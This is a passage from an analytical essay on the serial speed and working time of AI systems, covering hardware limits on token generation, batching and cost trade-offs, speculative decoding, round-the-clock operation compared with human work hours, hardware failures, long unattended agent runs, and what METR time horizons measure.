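An agent spends part of its working time generating tokens and the rest waiting for something else, such as a test, a search or a web page. Faster generation shortens only the first part. Harris describes the benefit of Ultrafast as less time spent writing between tool calls.

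Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 tokens, runs a test, reads the result and starts again. The writing takes about 18.5 seconds at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed and 1.3 seconds at 750 tokens a second. If the test takes one second, the higher speed makes the whole cycle about 8 times faster. With a ten-second test the cycle is 2.5 times faster, and with a one-minute test only 1.3 times.

Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that Ultrafast completed real tasks from GDPval 5.6 times faster than the standard service, with no loss of quality, though Cerebras sells the hardware and so has an interest in the result. The gain in token speed was much larger, at up to 14-fold. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, generating text took about 88% of the original time and everything else took 12%. In that case, no increase in token speed could make these tasks more than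 about 9 times faster than on the standard service. Because 14 is a maximum, everything else may have taken a smaller share of the time.

GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which requires few slow tools. Waiting for tools would take up a larger share of the time in software work with long test runs, and a still larger share in research that involves training models.

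The same company also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Ultrafast therefore finished about 7 times as fast, although Cerebras says it generates tokens 11 times as fast. The gap between these two figures is weaker evidence about time spent waiting, because the two models may have written different numbers of tokens.

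### Reaction time

A model that writes 750 tokens a second may still be slow to start answering. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes the time to the first token of any kind from the time to the first token of the answer, which for a reasoning model includes all its thinking beforehand. The time to the first answer token ranges from 3 seconds at low effort to 200 seconds at maximum effort for GPT-6 Astra, and is 232 seconds, almost four minutes, for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort.

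Some small models respond much sooner. Tiny Aya Global, the quickest that Artificial Analysis lists, begins its answer in 0.2 seconds, but it is far less capable than the leading models.

People react faster than that. The sprinters mentioned earlier begin to move within 150 milliseconds of the gun. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay by a roboticist at the humanoid robot maker 1X, estimates that people decide where to look and where to move their hands and feet about ten times a second. Turns in natural conversation change about five to ten times a second. Language models at the time needed about half a second to produce their first token, and voice assistants took half a second to a second to respond after the user stopped speaking. The essay compares the result to a phone call on a bad line, where each speaker has to wait before talking.

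These delays date from mid-2025, and faster generation should have shortened some of them. A robot that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each. In that time, a model generating 54 tokens a second can write about 5 tokens, while one generating 750 can write 75, enough for a short instruction and a little reasoning. But the model must first process the camera and microphone input, and if it runs in a remote data centre, signals also take time to travel there and back. *Ultra Instinct* also notes that a good assistant would have to notice a flash of surprise on someone's face while remembering a long conversation and thinking hard about its reply. In 2025, models could do each of these separately, but none could do them all at once at human speed.

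## What limits the speed of a single model: memory, communication and energy

Modern chips spend very little time on the arithmetic for each token. Most of the wait between tokens comes from moving data from memory to the arithmetic units and between chips. Companies can shorten this wait, but doing so usually raises the cost per token, so commercial services run well below the speed the hardware allows.

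### How several chips produce one token

A language model is a stack of layers, each consisting mostly of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A leading model has too many weights to fit on one chip, so companies usually split every layer across several. To produce a token, each chip reads its share of the first layer's weights from memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the latest token. The chips also read the stored context, a record of the earlier text that saves them from reprocessing it. Each chip then has only part of the layer's result, so the chips must exchange their parts before starting the next layer. They repeat this for every layer to complete the forward pass.

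The time for one token therefore has a lower bound:

time per token ≥ bytes read ÷ total memory bandwidth + number of layers × communication delay per layer

Chips can calculate while they read from memory, so arithmetic adds time only if it takes longer than the reading, which it rarely does for a single user. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, an Nvidia study of hardware limits, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) estimate that chips serving only a few users use at most 1% of their arithmetic capacity.

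The bound is easiest to see on a phone, which has only one chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights at half a byte each, or 4 gigabytes in total. The phone's memory moves about 77 gigabytes a second, so the model cannot write more than 19 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, is a better guide to what large systems can do, because its developer has published the design. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. At one byte each, those weights take up 49 gigabytes. Eight chips that each read 8 terabytes a second, about the rate of Nvidia's B300, can together read them in 0.8 milliseconds, which allows about 1,300 tokens a second. DeepSeek's own service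 delivers about 78 tokens a second.

The true gap is slightly larger. DeepSeek stores most of the weights in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. Based on the layer sizes in the report, and assuming one byte for each remaining weight, the chips read about 37 gigabytes per token. Reading that much takes 0.58 milliseconds, so the ceiling is about 1,700 tokens a second, 22 times the actual speed.

### Waiting for the other chips

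Communication explains part of the gap, though estimates of the delay differ widely. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips with very fast links, or 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16. Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes four, with delays based on Nvidia's standard software and H100 chips. For a group of eight chips, its formula gives about 9 microseconds per exchange, plus 4 to start the kernel that does the next multiplication. The table applies each assumption to V4 Pro on the same eight chips, with one user and almost no stored context.

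| Delay per exchange | Exchanges per layer | Time per token | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 ms | 1,700 |
| 0.2 microseconds | 3 | 0.61 ms | 1,600 |
| 1.5 microseconds | 3 | 0.85 ms | 1,200 |
| 13 microseconds, including kernel start | 4 | 3.7 ms | 270 |

In the last row, the chips spend 85% of the time waiting for each other or for a kernel to start. Erdil concludes that communication delay limits large-scale services more than memory bandwidth does. Davies and colleagues emphasize bandwidth more, but only because they assume much shorter delays. They warn that extra bandwidth is largely wasted unless each exchange between chips takes about a microsecond.

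Delays also arise inside a single chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user. Nvidia's L4 chip reached 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The H100 finished each operation so quickly that it spent much of its time waiting for the computer's main processor to launch the next one.

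Better software can hide some of these delays. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a single large kernel that sends one group of results while it calculates the next. *DeepSeek-V4* reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in general use and up to 1.96 times where delay matters most.

Adding chips shortens the time spent reading from memory, but it usually lengthens the delay each time the chips exchange data. Davies and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B, a model that uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, could reach 86 tokens a second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. Sixteen times as many chips therefore make it nine times as fast. By their figures, exchanges between chips take up more than 40% of the time for each token at 128 chips.

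Past a certain point, adding more of the same chips makes the model slower. In Erdil's simplest formula, the time to read the model's weights is inversely proportional to the number of chips, while the communication delay grows with the square root of that number. A single H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights of Llama 3 70B at two bytes each. By this formula, the model is fastest on 26 chips, at about 4.3 milliseconds per token, or 234 tokens a second.

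### Sharing the weights among users

Most of the remaining gap comes from the business decision to serve many users at once, since serving one at a time would leave expensive chips mostly idle. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) describes a small model with 7 billion weights running on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Reading the weights takes 7 milliseconds for each token, which limits one user to about 145 tokens a second, while the chip's arithmetic units could handle more than 10,000.

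Companies therefore process many users' tokens in a batch, so that the chips read each weight once and use it for every user. For a model that uses all of its weights for every token, Erdil's formula implies that an H100 can serve about 300 users before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Up to that point, if communication and context are negligible, serving an extra user costs almost nothing and doesn't slow the others down.

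V4 Pro benefits less from this because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 384 small networks, called experts, and selects 6 of them for each token. Different users' tokens may use different experts, so a larger batch reads more of the weights. If the choices are independent, a batch of b users reads a share of 1 − (1 − 6/384)ᵇ of the experts. The next table applies this formula to the same eight chips, ignoring communication and context.

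| Users in the batch | Share of experts read | Gigabytes read | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 37 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 16 | 22% | 197 | 325 | 5,200 |
| 64 | 64% | 516 | 124 | 7,900 |
| 256 | 98% | 785 | 82 | 20,900 |

With 256 users, each gets at most 82 tokens a second, close to the 78 that DeepSeek delivers. This is partly coincidence, because DeepSeek probably spreads the model over far more than eight chips and also uses speculative decoding (described below). But the table shows that batching could explain most of the gap without any fault in the hardware. By batching, the company gives up 95% of the possible speed for each user but gets 12 times as much output from the same chips.

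Users cannot share stored context, since each has a different conversation. Davies and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B needs about 16 gigabytes to store one user's context for a 64,000-token text. For 32 such users, the total is 504 gigabytes, which is more than the weights take up, and the chips have to read all of it for every round of tokens. DeepSeek has reduced this burden by compressing the stored context. For a million-token text, V4 Pro's stored context is about 2% of the size it would be in a common older design.

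### What speed costs

A company can serve each user faster by using smaller batches or spreading the model over more chips, but both raise the cost per token. If each H100 rents for $2 an hour, Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of V4, would cost $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens a second, with 247 users sharing 54 chips. Its maximum speed is 215 tokens a second, with one user on 14 chips, which works out at about $36 per million tokens. Less than twice the speed therefore costs about 33 times as much per token.

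Tests of V4 Pro show the same pattern. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · Speculative Decoding*, by the AI chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the cost of running the model on B300s at several speeds. The table's last column gives energy per token, calculated from the firm's figures for output per megawatt.

| Tokens a second for each user | Users at once | Cost per million tokens | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
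| 38 | about 780 | $0.13 | 0.4 joules |
| 60 | about 24 | $0.97 | 3.1 joules |
| 83 | about 11 | $1.42 | 4.9 joules |

Slightly more than doubling the speed multiplies the cost per token by 11 and the energy per token by 12. For comparison, DeepSeek charges $3.96 per million output tokens at peak hours and half that at other times.

With better links between chips, a model can run faster before its cost per token rises steeply. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T NVIDIA Blackwell* covers coding by AI agents on a system of 72 tightly connected chips. A million tokens cost under one cent at 100 tokens a second, 2.8 cents at 150 and 17 cents at 200. These amounts can't be compared with those in the table because the workload is different, but the steep rise now starts above 100 tokens a second. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, which isolates the effect of the links, a 72-chip system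 produced almost three times as many tokens per chip as B300 servers of the same generation, at 155 tokens a second per user. Those tests went up to 284 tokens a second, so V4 Pro can already run more than three times as fast as DeepSeek serves it.

A single model's maximum speed has grown more slowly than the arithmetic capacity of chips. Erdil estimates that the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. At a fixed cost per token, each generation made the model about 25% faster. Forecasts that assume a model's serial speed will grow as fast as the world's stock of compute are therefore probably too optimistic, unless designers concentrate on reducing delay.

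### Ways past the bound

The only ways to speed up a model are to read fewer bytes, read them faster, cut the delay between chips, or get more than one token from each pass.

The most direct way to read a model's weights faster is to keep them in memory on the chip itself, which is much faster than the stacked memory beside it. Davies and colleagues compare a current chip, which reads 4 terabytes a second, with a design that uses only on-chip memory and reads 117 terabytes a second. But the faster design holds only half a gigabyte. V4 Pro's weights take up about 800 gigabytes, so they would fill about 1,600 of these chips, all of which would have to communicate. A chip as large as a whole silicon wafer holds more and keeps most of the communication on one piece of silicon. Cerebras makes chips this size, and they run the Ultrafast mode of GPT-5.6 Sol.

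Davies and colleagues at Nvidia expect new kinds of memory and wafer-sized chips to let large models generate 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second with long texts. They also estimate that, at low speeds, designs with only on-chip memory produce up to ten times fewer tokens per watt than designs that also use off-chip memory. Nvidia has an interest in that conclusion because it mostly sells chips that use off-chip memory, but the conclusion has a sound basis, since on-chip memory takes up far more silicon per byte.

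Lower precision means storing each weight in fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the time spent reading them but leaves the delay between chips unchanged. In Erdil's simplified formula, a large model already running at its maximum speed speeds up by only about 26%. Rounding the weights too coarsely also makes the model's answers worse. DeepSeek limited this loss of quality by training V4 with the rounding already in place.

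Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one pass of the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, just as it processes the tokens of a user's question together. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gave it q, the program always accepts the token when p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token with one drawn from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. The output follows exactly the same probability distribution as the large model's own, so quality does not fall.

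The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the draft's tokens. If it accepts each token with 80% probability and the draft is five tokens long, each round yields 3.4 tokens on average by Erdil's formula. If each pass of the small model takes a twentieth as long as one of the large model, the two together generate text about 2.7 times as fast as the large model alone. Erdil finds that speculative decoding would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at only a slightly higher cost per token.

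Each token added to a draft helps less than the one before, because a rejected token also discards everything after it. With V4 Pro, the first token of a seven-token draft is accepted more than 70% of the time and the last less than 10%, according to the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models (vLLM, 2026). In mixture-of-experts models, each drafted token may also need different experts, which adds to the data that must be read. If the choices of experts were independent, checking eight tokens for one user of V4 Pro would mean reading about 116 gigabytes instead of 37.

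*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek dealt with some of these problems. Drafting all the tokens at once is quick, but the guesses may not fit together. Where both "of course" and "no problem" would make sense, the draft may come out as "of problem". DSpark therefore drafts in parallel, then uses a very small extra network to adjust each token to the one before. It also estimates each token's chance of being accepted and, when the chips are busy, sends only the likelier ones for checking. In live use, V4 Pro generated text 57% to 78% faster for each user than with DeepSeek's earlier drafting method, at the same total output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a smaller model in the family uses the same technique with drafts of five tokens.

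Diffusion models go further by filling in a whole passage over several runs. Each run still has to read the weights and wait for every exchange between chips, but that time is spread over all the tokens in the passage. The runs also do far more arithmetic, which adds little delay on an idle chip but a lot on a busy one. Diffusion models are therefore most attractive when one user needs an answer quickly.

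The last way to gain speed is to use a smaller model. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the shortest time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. Google's PaLM models fit it well, with best times of 4 milliseconds at 8 billion weights, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion. Adding layers slows a model more than making them wider, because every extra layer adds exchanges that have to happen in sequence. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) warns against confusing a fast mode, which runs the same model in smaller batches, with a cut-down model such as Codex-Spark.

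### How much speed would buyers want?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that present speeds are nowhere near the limit. He starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras hardware ran a model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He lists ten ways to go faster, including programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorter reasoning, chips with the weights built into the circuits, and higher clock speeds with stronger cooling. He would not be surprised if all ten together cut the task to 10 milliseconds, the time a virtual-reality headset needs to draw a new image.

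That would be 150 times faster. Ten independent improvements would each have to contribute a factor of only about 1.65, so the guess is less extreme than it sounds. But the improvements are not independent. For example, a chip with built-in weights doesn't have to read them from memory, so lower precision would save it much less time. At one millisecond per pass, only ten passes fit in 10 milliseconds, so most of the gain would have to come from writing the program in very few steps. Davies and colleagues similarly conclude from their work on hardware that reaching 10,000 tokens a second on large models will require better algorithms as well as better chips. Taalas has already passed that speed with built-in weights, but only for a small model.

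Even if such speeds are possible, buyers may prefer to spend the money on something else. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that thinking speed trades off against thinking quality, and that the best balance is not necessarily far above human speed. His evidence was that many people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 even though GPT-4 wrote more slowly. For the most complex and valuable decisions, such as running a company, he guessed that AI systems would end up within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed.

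Another researcher replied that this could not last if AI led to explosive growth. An economy that doubles every few weeks has to design and build things extremely quickly, so the thinking behind them would need to be much faster too. He also predicted that people would strongly prefer models that write faster than humans for many applications. Barnett agreed for some uses, but expected quality to matter more than speed in the most demanding ones.

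Market evidence since then partly supports each of them. Leading models still write at 50 to 100 tokens a second in standard service, and customers often choose effort settings that make them wait many minutes for a better answer. But Kan and colleagues found in April 2026 that many of their own engineers would pay six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. Some kept using Claude Opus 4.6 after the slightly better Opus 4.7 came out, because the new model had no fast mode yet. These engineers all worked at one well-funded firm, and they were willing to give up only a little quality. Erdil's estimate also suggests that customers value speed highly. To match the speeds that companies offered in 2024, he had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed makes it worth about eight times as much.

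Most of this evidence comes from people who wait for the answer. Owners have less reason to pay for speed when an AI system works alone for days, unless a competitor might finish first or the work is a long sequence of steps that each depend on the one before.

### Signal delay, energy and heat

The first physical limit that no chip design can avoid is the time signals take to cross the machine. If V4 Pro ran on a machine two metres across, with four exchanges across it in each of the model's 61 layers, signals moving at 200 million metres a second would spend about 2.4 microseconds per token in transit. That delay alone would limit the model to about 410,000 tokens a second, more than 5,000 times the speed DeepSeek offers. In a machine 100 metres across, the same exchanges would take 122 microseconds, and the limit would fall to about 8,200 tokens a second. A model with fewer layers would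 have a higher limit.

Energy is a tighter constraint. An H100 at full load uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per arithmetic operation. V4 Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token, which would take 0.07 joules at that rate. Tokens in SemiAnalysis' tests took much more, 0.4 to 4.9 joules, because moving data, processing the prompt and running partly idle chips also use energy. Better use of existing chips could therefore save a good deal of energy, even without better transistors.

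In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how much more energy-efficient CMOS chips, the kind used today, could become. They added up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and the energy lost to leaking current. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on how small and reliable transistors can become.

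Landauer's bound, the minimum heat that thermodynamics requires for erasing one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each arithmetic operation erases around a thousand bits, an H100 uses about 200,000 times the minimum energy. A computer that erased no bits could in theory use less than this minimum, but nobody has built one that does useful work at scale.

Heat would probably limit speed long before signal delay did. Reading a bit from stacked memory takes about 4 picojoules, so reading the 37 gigabytes that V4 Pro needs per token takes about 1.2 joules. At 410,000 tokens a second for a single user, reading alone would release about 500 kilowatts inside the two-metre machine, roughly four times what a present rack of 72 chips draws. Cooling might handle far more than that, and Gwern quotes the programmer John Carmack describing a single tightly packed machine that gives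 off a gigawatt in a pool of circulating coolant. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that current chips already reach their power limit and slow down when software keeps arithmetic, memory and communication busy at once.

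## Working without sleep, rest or food

An AI system can work all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. At equal speed and skill, the AI system gets 4.2 times as much done. Over a year the factor rises to 4.9, because people take holidays and work only about 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours. The factor of 3 in *Slow corporations* appears to leave out weekends.

These numbers are small compared with the 10,000 or million from the argument from neurons, and better hardware cannot raise them, since a week has only 168 hours. But constant work shortens a chain of dependent steps, which extra copies cannot do. A project that needs 400 hours of sequential thinking takes a person ten weeks at 40 hours a week, while a machine that thinks at the same pace without stopping takes 2.4 weeks. Human teams can get part of this gain by working in shifts, though they lose time at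 each handover.

A leading model at standard speed writes 48 times as fast as an ordinary typist, so in 24 hours it writes 144 times as much as the typist does in an eight-hour day. That figure already includes the factor of 3 for the longer day, so multiplying it by 3 again would count the extra hours twice.

The same error can occur with estimates of throughput. Chips in a data centre already run day and night, so any yearly total of tokens or arithmetic operations includes the nights. The H100 in *Slow corporations* supplies the thinking of five people who never stop, which equals 21 employees on a 40-hour week. A forecast that starts from 21 employees already includes the factor of 4.2. Labs also run experiments overnight already, so AI systems that do research at night don't give a lab more chip-hours for experiments. They only shorten the time a finished result waits for someone to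 look at it.

### What people lose and gain by stopping

People cannot close much of the gap by working longer. The best-known evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analysed 122 weekly output records, mostly from 1916, for four groups of workers whose weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, it rose more and more slowly until it peaked at about 63 hours, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. Output was about 10% lower for the same weekly hours when workers had no Sunday rest day. By these estimates, a worker produced slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days.

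soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* gives Pencavel's later estimate for weeks of 49 hours or more, in which 1% more hours went with only 0.17% more output. On that basis, a worker at the 63-hour peak produces as much as 51 hours of fresh work would. A machine that works all 168 hours at a steady rate would still do 3.3 times as much as this worker.

The munitions data may understate the harm from long hours, because workers who fell ill dropped out of the records. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, also examined whether a long week lowers output in the next one by leaving too little time to recover. By contrast, a study of a modern call centre, described by soon.works, found no threshold. Over 33,123 working days, a 1% longer working day went with about 0.9% more calls. Neither study assigned hours at random,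 and munitions and call-centre work are not much like research.

Lost sleep does more obvious damage to mental work. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) kept 48 healthy adults in a laboratory and allowed most of them four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. Those limited to six hours or less eventually performed as badly on tests of attention and memory as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. They were largely unaware of how much worse they had become.

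Some of the time people spend away from work also helps their work. In *Sleep Inspires Insight*, Wagner, Gais and colleagues (2004) taught people a slow method for solving number puzzles that had a hidden shortcut. Eight hours later, 59% of those who had slept found the shortcut, compared with 23% of those who had stayed awake. Sleep itself may matter less than this suggests. Brodt and colleagues (2018) concluded from a later experiment that a break helps people solve problems whether or not they sleep during it. Either way, some of a researcher's 128 hours off contribute to their work, so the factor of 4.2 is somewhat too high for creative work, though nobody has measured by how much.

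A language model gains nothing from rest. Its weights don't change while it is idle, so it resumes exactly where it stopped.

### What interrupts a machine

Machines also stop, mostly because parts fail. In an ordinary large training run every chip has to work at once, so one failure halts them all, and failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips in which each network link lasts five years on average. At that rate, some link fails about every 26 minutes.

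*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how often Meta's training of Llama 3 405B was interrupted. Over 54 days on 16,384 chips, the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and hardware caused roughly 78% of the unexpected ones. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Its speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because midday heat slowed the chips.

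Newer systems recover faster. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance kept a 9,600-chip system productive 97% of the time over three months, despite more than 38,000 detected failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97% for a Meta job on about 32,000 chips. But at 100,000 chips, a failure came every 18 minutes and restarting took up to 10 minutes, which left as little as 8 minutes for training.

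Meta addressed this by dividing the chips into groups, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the others continue without it until it catches up. This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3. The table converts the share of time each job spent working productively into hours a week, to compare with a person's 40-hour week.

| Training job | Chips | Productive share of time | Productive hours a week |
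|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% | over 151 |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 97% | 163 |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 95–97% | 160–163 |
| Meta, all chips restart | about 100,000 | 44% | 74 |
| Meta, one group restarts | about 100,000 | 80% | 134 |

Faults that don't stop the job can be worse than those that do. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without warning. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, but finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, the error damaged only 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights.

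A model that is only answering requests needs far fewer chips, so hardware failures rarely interrupt it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% at IBM. If that rate applies to each server, an agent running on one server would meet a failure about once every 20 to 50 months. Because the agent's work up to that point is mostly text, another server can continue it. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), a guide for software developers, explains how to build agents that survive such failures, but cautions that they can still make mistakes. For example, an agent that loses its connection while placing an order may not know whether the order went through.

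Service outages reduce working time only slightly on average. A service that is down 1% of the time loses 88 hours a year, which lowers the yearly factor from 4.9 to 4.8. Usage limits can reduce the working time available to a customer much more. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, partly because some customers were running its coding agent around the clock.

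The closest thing a model has to tiredness is filling its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. A model that writes 54 tokens a second fills a window of a million tokens in about five hours. At 750 tokens a second, it takes 22 minutes. Answers often get worse well before the window is full. AI Council's *When Your AI Agent Runs for 16 Days Straight* (2026), a summary of a talk by the start-up Factory, describes a common remedy. One agent divides the project into parts, gives each to a new agent with an empty context, and checks the work at every milestone. The drawback is that a new agent lacks any information the previous one found but didn't record.

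Mistakes accumulate too. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never notices its errors, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. Tests that catch errors early improve these odds greatly. Gorman (2026), a software trainer, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that many long runs look successful only because nobody has found the faults. He recommends mutation testing, in which a programmer plants bugs in the code to see whether its tests catch them. He finds that it usually shows a high chance that code from unattended runs contains undetected faults.

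### How long agents have run alone

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex had worked alone for more than seven hours at a time, and Anthropic reported more than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Runs in 2026 were longer, and developers described the results in more detail.

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-5.3-Codex built a design tool from an empty folder. The model ran for about 25 hours, used 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code, or about 1,200 lines an hour. One of Erdil's commenters expected 15 times that rate, 18,000 lines an hour, from a model writing 50 tokens a second. The difference gives a fair idea of how much of an agent's time goes into planning, testing and rewriting.

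In *Running a Codex Agent for 42h*, a developer reports a longer run, in which an agent took 42 hours and 17 minutes to reorganize a large program. The program already had thorough tests, and the developer had written a detailed plan. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) likewise recommends giving agents a reliable way to check their answers and a lasting record of their progress before leaving them to work for several days.

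Larger runs use many agents. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had thousands of agents write most of a web browser in one continuous week. Its chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026). Factory's 16-day run was longer, but Factory sells the system that produced it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a group of Claude agents that worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week, but the agents had many times more working hours. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

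So agents can work for days, and the length of a task is no longer the main obstacle. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) describes a mode under test in which Codex would find itself new tasks until a user puts it "to sleep". Reliability is a bigger problem. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run models. If an agent goes wrong in its second hour and works for another 40, those extra hours are wasted. Many agents also have to stop and wait for a person's decision.

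### What a time horizon measures

People often take METR's time horizon for the length of time an agent can run, but it is a scale of task difficulty. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve, which has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the person's time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks. The agent's own working time does not appear in the formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one with a 12-hour horizon might need only two or three hours for a 12-hour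 task.

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could do, about half the time, tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the common mistake of treating this as the length of time the model can run, saying METR found that it "could work for" at least 16 hours. Similarly, Codex's 25-hour run does not show a 25-hour time horizon, because nobody timed a person on the same job or measured how often such runs succeed.

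METR wants tasks in which each step depends on what came before, such as debugging a complex system, which makes the time horizon relevant to serial work. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand copies could solve them in parallel.

Time-horizon estimates are also less precise than they look. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40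 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

A long time horizon on METR's tasks is weak evidence that an agent can safely work alone for even a few hours in a real company. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times too long for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times too long for real work inside Google.

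### Electricity and cooling

Machines run on electricity instead of food. The human brain uses about 20 watts and the whole body about 100, day and night. Since the body needs energy for all 168 hours of the week but a person works for only 40, each working hour takes about 420 watt-hours of food.

The power drawn by one running copy of a model depends mostly on how fast it writes. A copy here means one stream of text, since many streams share the same chips. SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro give the energy per token at three speeds, and multiplying that by tokens per second gives the power in watts.

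| Tokens a second for each copy | Watts per copy | Copies per megawatt | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 15 | 66,000 | 2.5 million |
| 60 | 190 | 5,400 | 320,000 |
| 83 | 410 | 2,500 | 200,000 |

The slowest copy uses less power than a brain, and the fastest uses about as much as a working person gets from food. Neither comparison accounts for the quality of the thinking or the number of tokens a model needs to match one human thought.

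With a fixed supply of power, an operator must choose between more copies and faster ones. Going from 38 to 83 tokens a second makes each copy 2.2 times faster but cuts the number of copies by a factor of 27. Even with an exponent of 0.4, which heavily discounts parallel work, losing that many copies is equivalent to making each one 3.7 times slower, which outweighs the gain in speed. A lab short of power should therefore run many slow copies for most research and save the fast ones for long chains of dependent steps.

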